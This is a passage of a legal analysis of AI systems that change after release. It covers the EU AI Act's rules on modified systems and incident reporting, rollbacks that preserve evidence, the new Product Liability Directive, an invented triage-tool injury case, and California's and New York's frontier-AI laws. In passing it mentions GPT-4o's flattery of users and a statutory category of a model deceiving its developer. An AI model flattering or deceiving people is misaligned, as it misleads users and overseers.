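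The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system but still has to help. Since the Omnibus, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have these duties if it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one.

A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of components and made breaches of either paragraph punishable by fines. Schnurr asked whether a supplier that forbids high-risk use could still owe help under this second paragraph. Under the amended wording it apparently could, because only the first paragraph exempts suppliers that forbid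 such use.

The Act contains little about companies warning one another of changes. Schnurr finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. A provider that wants notice of its supplier's updates should therefore require it in the written agreement.

Article 25 suits agents poorly because it depends on someone deciding what a system is for. If an office assistant starts ranking job candidates while carrying out a broader task, nobody has deliberately changed its purpose. Schnurr asks for guidance on who is responsible in that case. Until there is guidance, blocking the assistant's access to applicants' files would prevent the problem.

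For general-purpose models, the European Commission uses a different test, based on computing power. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for any other.

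Suppose a supplier trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. A medical software company that trains the model further with 10²¹ operations is 10,000 times below the threshold, and a company that edits only the prompt uses no training compute. The threshold is easy to apply but is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. It determines who must document the model, and a company below it can still be the provider of a high-risk product built on that model.

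### Reporting a serious incident

*Article 73*, as it currently appears on the European Commission's page, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

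The provider must report within 15 days of when it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days after a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement affecting people in several countries. A reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident is enough to require a report, even if the provider doesn't know which change was responsible. The first report can be incomplete.

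The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what "indirectly" means. If a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify, the system has indirectly caused the harm. The draft would give a deployer 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would have to take over the provider's duties.

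Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires them to report injuries. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

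### Rolling back without destroying the evidence

After an incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes."

A rollback changes the system that caused the harm. The ban's literal wording covers only investigations, so a provider could argue that a rollback made to protect people is corrective action, which the ban doesn't cover. The Commission's draft is broader and would require notice before any change that could hinder the authorities' assessment, such as software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. On that reading, if Grok had been a high-risk system, xAI would have had to give notice before deleting the old instructions behind its antisemitic posts.

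The provider must inform the authorities before a rollback but need not wait for their permission, so it can send a two-sentence notice and start the rollback a minute later. But the notice does not preserve evidence. If the rollback overwrites the faulty configuration, an investigator can no longer run a replay test on it.

A preserved copy solves most of this problem. The provider could act in this order:

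1. Stop the harm without changing the system, by switching it off or sending its work to people.
2. Copy the whole configuration, including memory, prompts, filters and routing settings, and suspend automatic deletion of logs.
3. Tell the authority what happened, what the copy contains and what will change.
4. Restore the earlier version for users, and run the copy only where it can't affect anyone.

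If copying takes hours and the system cannot be switched off safely, protecting people should come first. In that case, the provider can save the prompt and logs, which takes seconds, and send the notice before rolling back.

Agents need particular care because a rollback tool that also restores memory, as Replit's does, would replace the notes an investigator wanted to read. A maker that rents its model can't copy the weights, so its contract should require the supplier to keep the version in use on the day of an incident. Even a perfect copy of the weights may not reproduce a fault in the serving software, such as the intermittent compiler fault that affected Claude.

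The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but only for systems the Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Makers of medical devices already face the conflict between rolling back a system and preserving evidence, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation contains almost the same ban on altering a device before informing the authorities.

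### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a directive from 1985 and covers compensation, which the AI Act's reporting rules do not. Member states must put the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

The directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains that an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of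 private data. The hotel guest who lost a room could not claim under the directive, because the loss was purely financial.

**Control after sale.** Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, including an update, that was within its control. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, control includes approving a third party's modifications and being able to supply updates. Nearly every company that runs an AI service can supply updates.

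A manufacturer can also be liable if it fails to provide an update that the product needs to remain safe. A company that freezes its model to avoid the AI Act's duties could therefore become liable for leaving a known danger in place. However, releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

**Continued learning.** Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer therefore probably could not avoid liability by arguing that its agent wrote the dangerous procedure into memory by itself.

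Under the recitals, if an update or continued learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as entering the market when the modification happens. A tool sold in 2025, before the cut-off date, could therefore come under the new rules after a large update in 2027, though courts will have to decide how large the update must be.

The most useful provisions for someone hurt by an AI system may be those on evidence. Once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. In some situations the court must presume part of the claim, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

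| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, the causal link, or both |

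The second row connects the directive to the AI Act. Once the high-risk duties apply, a claimant may benefit from a presumption of defect if the provider skips a required assessment after a substantial modification.

The duty to disclose in the first row covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a manufacturer that routinely deletes its logs after a week may have little to hand over. The claimant could then try to rely on the last row, but would still have to show that a defect was likely. Rules on how long to keep logs therefore matter for compensation as well as for engineering.

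### A triage tool with two changes

The following example and its numbers are invented. An emergency department in an EU country uses a tool that reads a nurse's notes and sorts patients into "see now" and "can wait". The maker put it on the market in January 2027. The tool runs on a language model that the maker rents from a supplier and calls by an alias.

On Monday 1 March 2027, the maker adds an instruction to the prompt to reserve "see now" for clear emergencies. On Wednesday, the supplier points the alias at new weights. On Friday, a woman arrives with jaw pain and nausea, and the tool rates her as safe to wait. She is having a heart attack, and the delay leaves her with permanent heart damage.

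The hospital goes back to sorting patients by hand. The maker saves the prompt and the logs, informs the device regulator and restores the old prompt. The supplier still has both sets of weights, so the maker can replay the nurse's notes 1,000 times under each combination of prompt and weights. The tool wrongly answers "can wait" 4 times with the old prompt and old weights, 9 times with only the new prompt, 7 times with only the new weights, and 210 times with the new prompt and new weights.

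The maker reports the injury under the Medical Device Regulation, within 10 days if the serious harm was unanticipated and otherwise within 15. It would still do so after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, because of the exemption for devices. If further replays showed that the tool often misses heart attacks in women but seldom in men, that could be discrimination. If the discrimination was serious and widespread enough, the maker would also have to report it under the AI Act.

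**The claim against the maker.** The woman can sue the maker without proving whether the prompt or the weights caused the harm. The maker wrote the prompt. It also chose an alias, knowing that the supplier would point that alias at new models, so a court could well find that the maker had consented to the new weights. The maker would have a better argument if the supplier had promised to keep a snapshot fixed and then changed it without notice. Even then, the fact that the maker could still update the tool would count against it.

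The replay results are strong evidence that the changes caused the wrong answer, since it appeared in only 0.4% of runs with the original configuration, compared with 21% after the changes. They don't show that earlier treatment would have prevented her heart damage, which is a question for cardiologists. The presumption of a causal link could help her, because heart damage is a typical result of delayed treatment.

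**The claim against the supplier.** The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* specifies that the component must have been integrated or connected under the product manufacturer's control. The supplier would answer that its weights were not defective, since they failed only 7 times with the old prompt. It also has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product, which here includes the maker's new prompt line. The maker could reply that this line was almost harmless until the weights changed. The replay supports both arguments, so it cannot settle the dispute.

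If both companies are liable, the woman can collect the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. How they split the amount will probably depend on their contract, whether the supplier announced the change, and whether the maker had tested its new line on any weights other than the old ones. The hospital may also be liable under national law if its staff were careless, but this would not reduce what the maker owes the woman.

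If all this happened in 2029, the maker would also have to ask whether either change was a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The prompt edit affected the tool's accuracy, so it probably was one, unless the first assessment had planned for it. The new weights are harder to classify because Article 25 makes a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. Read literally, this could make the supplier the provider of every high-risk product that calls its alias, even products it doesn't know about. The maker would then no longer be the provider of its own tool. It would make more sense to treat the maker as having accepted the change by choosing an alias, but the Act doesn't say so.

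### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The maker of the triage tool would deal mainly with the FDA, and the woman would sue under state law. The two main state laws on advanced AI apply instead to developers of frontier models, which California defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's governor threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it, then settled for a compromise that kept several New York provisions. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

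| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| Who receives reports or enforces | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | The Department of Financial Services makes rules and has enforcement powers |
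| When a changed model needs new disclosure | On release of a substantially modified version | Apparently the same, since the text follows California's |

New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but it may start later. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days run from discovery. A developer that investigates for four weeks before making that determination could therefore report later in New York than in California.

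Berman and Oberfield add that a developer can separate what it controlled from what third parties controlled in its report. This helps with attribution, provided that the regulator does not treat the developer's version as settled.

Few of the incidents in earlier sections would count as "critical safety incidents" under California law. The term covers injuries or deaths caused by stolen or tampered weights or by loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's posts and Claude's garbled text all fall well short of this definition. The Medicare portal breach probably does too, based on what OpenAI and the Australian government have disclosed.

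These thresholds focus regulators on the worst dangers and spare developers from reporting every bad answer. But they also will leave the states with little information about ordinary failures after updates, and those failures may be the best early evidence of a weak release process.

SB 53's disclosure rules are more relevant to changing models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The statute does not define how large a change must be to count as substantial, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. They therefore set their own test for when an update requires a new report, much as a provider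 under the AI Act can set the limits of its own exemption.

An edit to a system prompt would probably not count as a substantial modification in either state, because both laws concern the model. New York's department might narrow this gap by issuing rules that give examples of substantial modifications. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad.

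Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not cancel either law, because only an act of Congress or a valid federal rule can override (pre-empt) state law. A court may have to decide whether federal and state law conflict. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act more than three months after the order. A developer preparing for 1 January should still check for a court injunction or a new federal statute.

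### The final seller or the model supplier

One argument for holding the final seller responsible is that an injured person knows which product failed but may never have heard of the company behind the model. The seller also chose the model, wrote the prompt and decided whether to call an alias or a snapshot, and it is the only company that can test the finished product. A supplier with thousands of customers cannot know that one of them sorts heart patients. If it faced liability for every use, it might refuse medical customers or raise its prices. If the seller has to pay, it has a reason to demand notice of changes to the model, and it can insure against the remaining risk.

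This works less well if the seller is small. Suppose a supplier's silent update causes €50,000 of damage at each of 200 small companies. The total is €10 million, but no single company loses enough to justify suing a large supplier, whose standard terms may exclude the claim. The supplier then has little financial reason to test its updates on medical questions or keep old versions available. If a seller goes bankrupt, its victims also get nothing, even though the supplier that changed the model could easily have paid.

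Often the supplier also holds the only records of what changed, and only it can preserve a withdrawn model for a replay test. The directive's disclosure rule applies to defendants, so a claimant who can't sue the supplier may have to rely on other national rules to get those records.

The directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from either company if both are liable. This is better than making the seller the only defendant, because the victim doesn't have to work out the supply chain and the companies are left to dispute their shares. The supplier's share should depend on what it did. A seller that chose the alias without testing should bear most of the cost if the supplier offered a fixed snapshot, announced the new version and kept the old one available. The supplier should bear most of the cost if it changed a supposedly fixed service without notice or can't produce the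 version that caused the harm.
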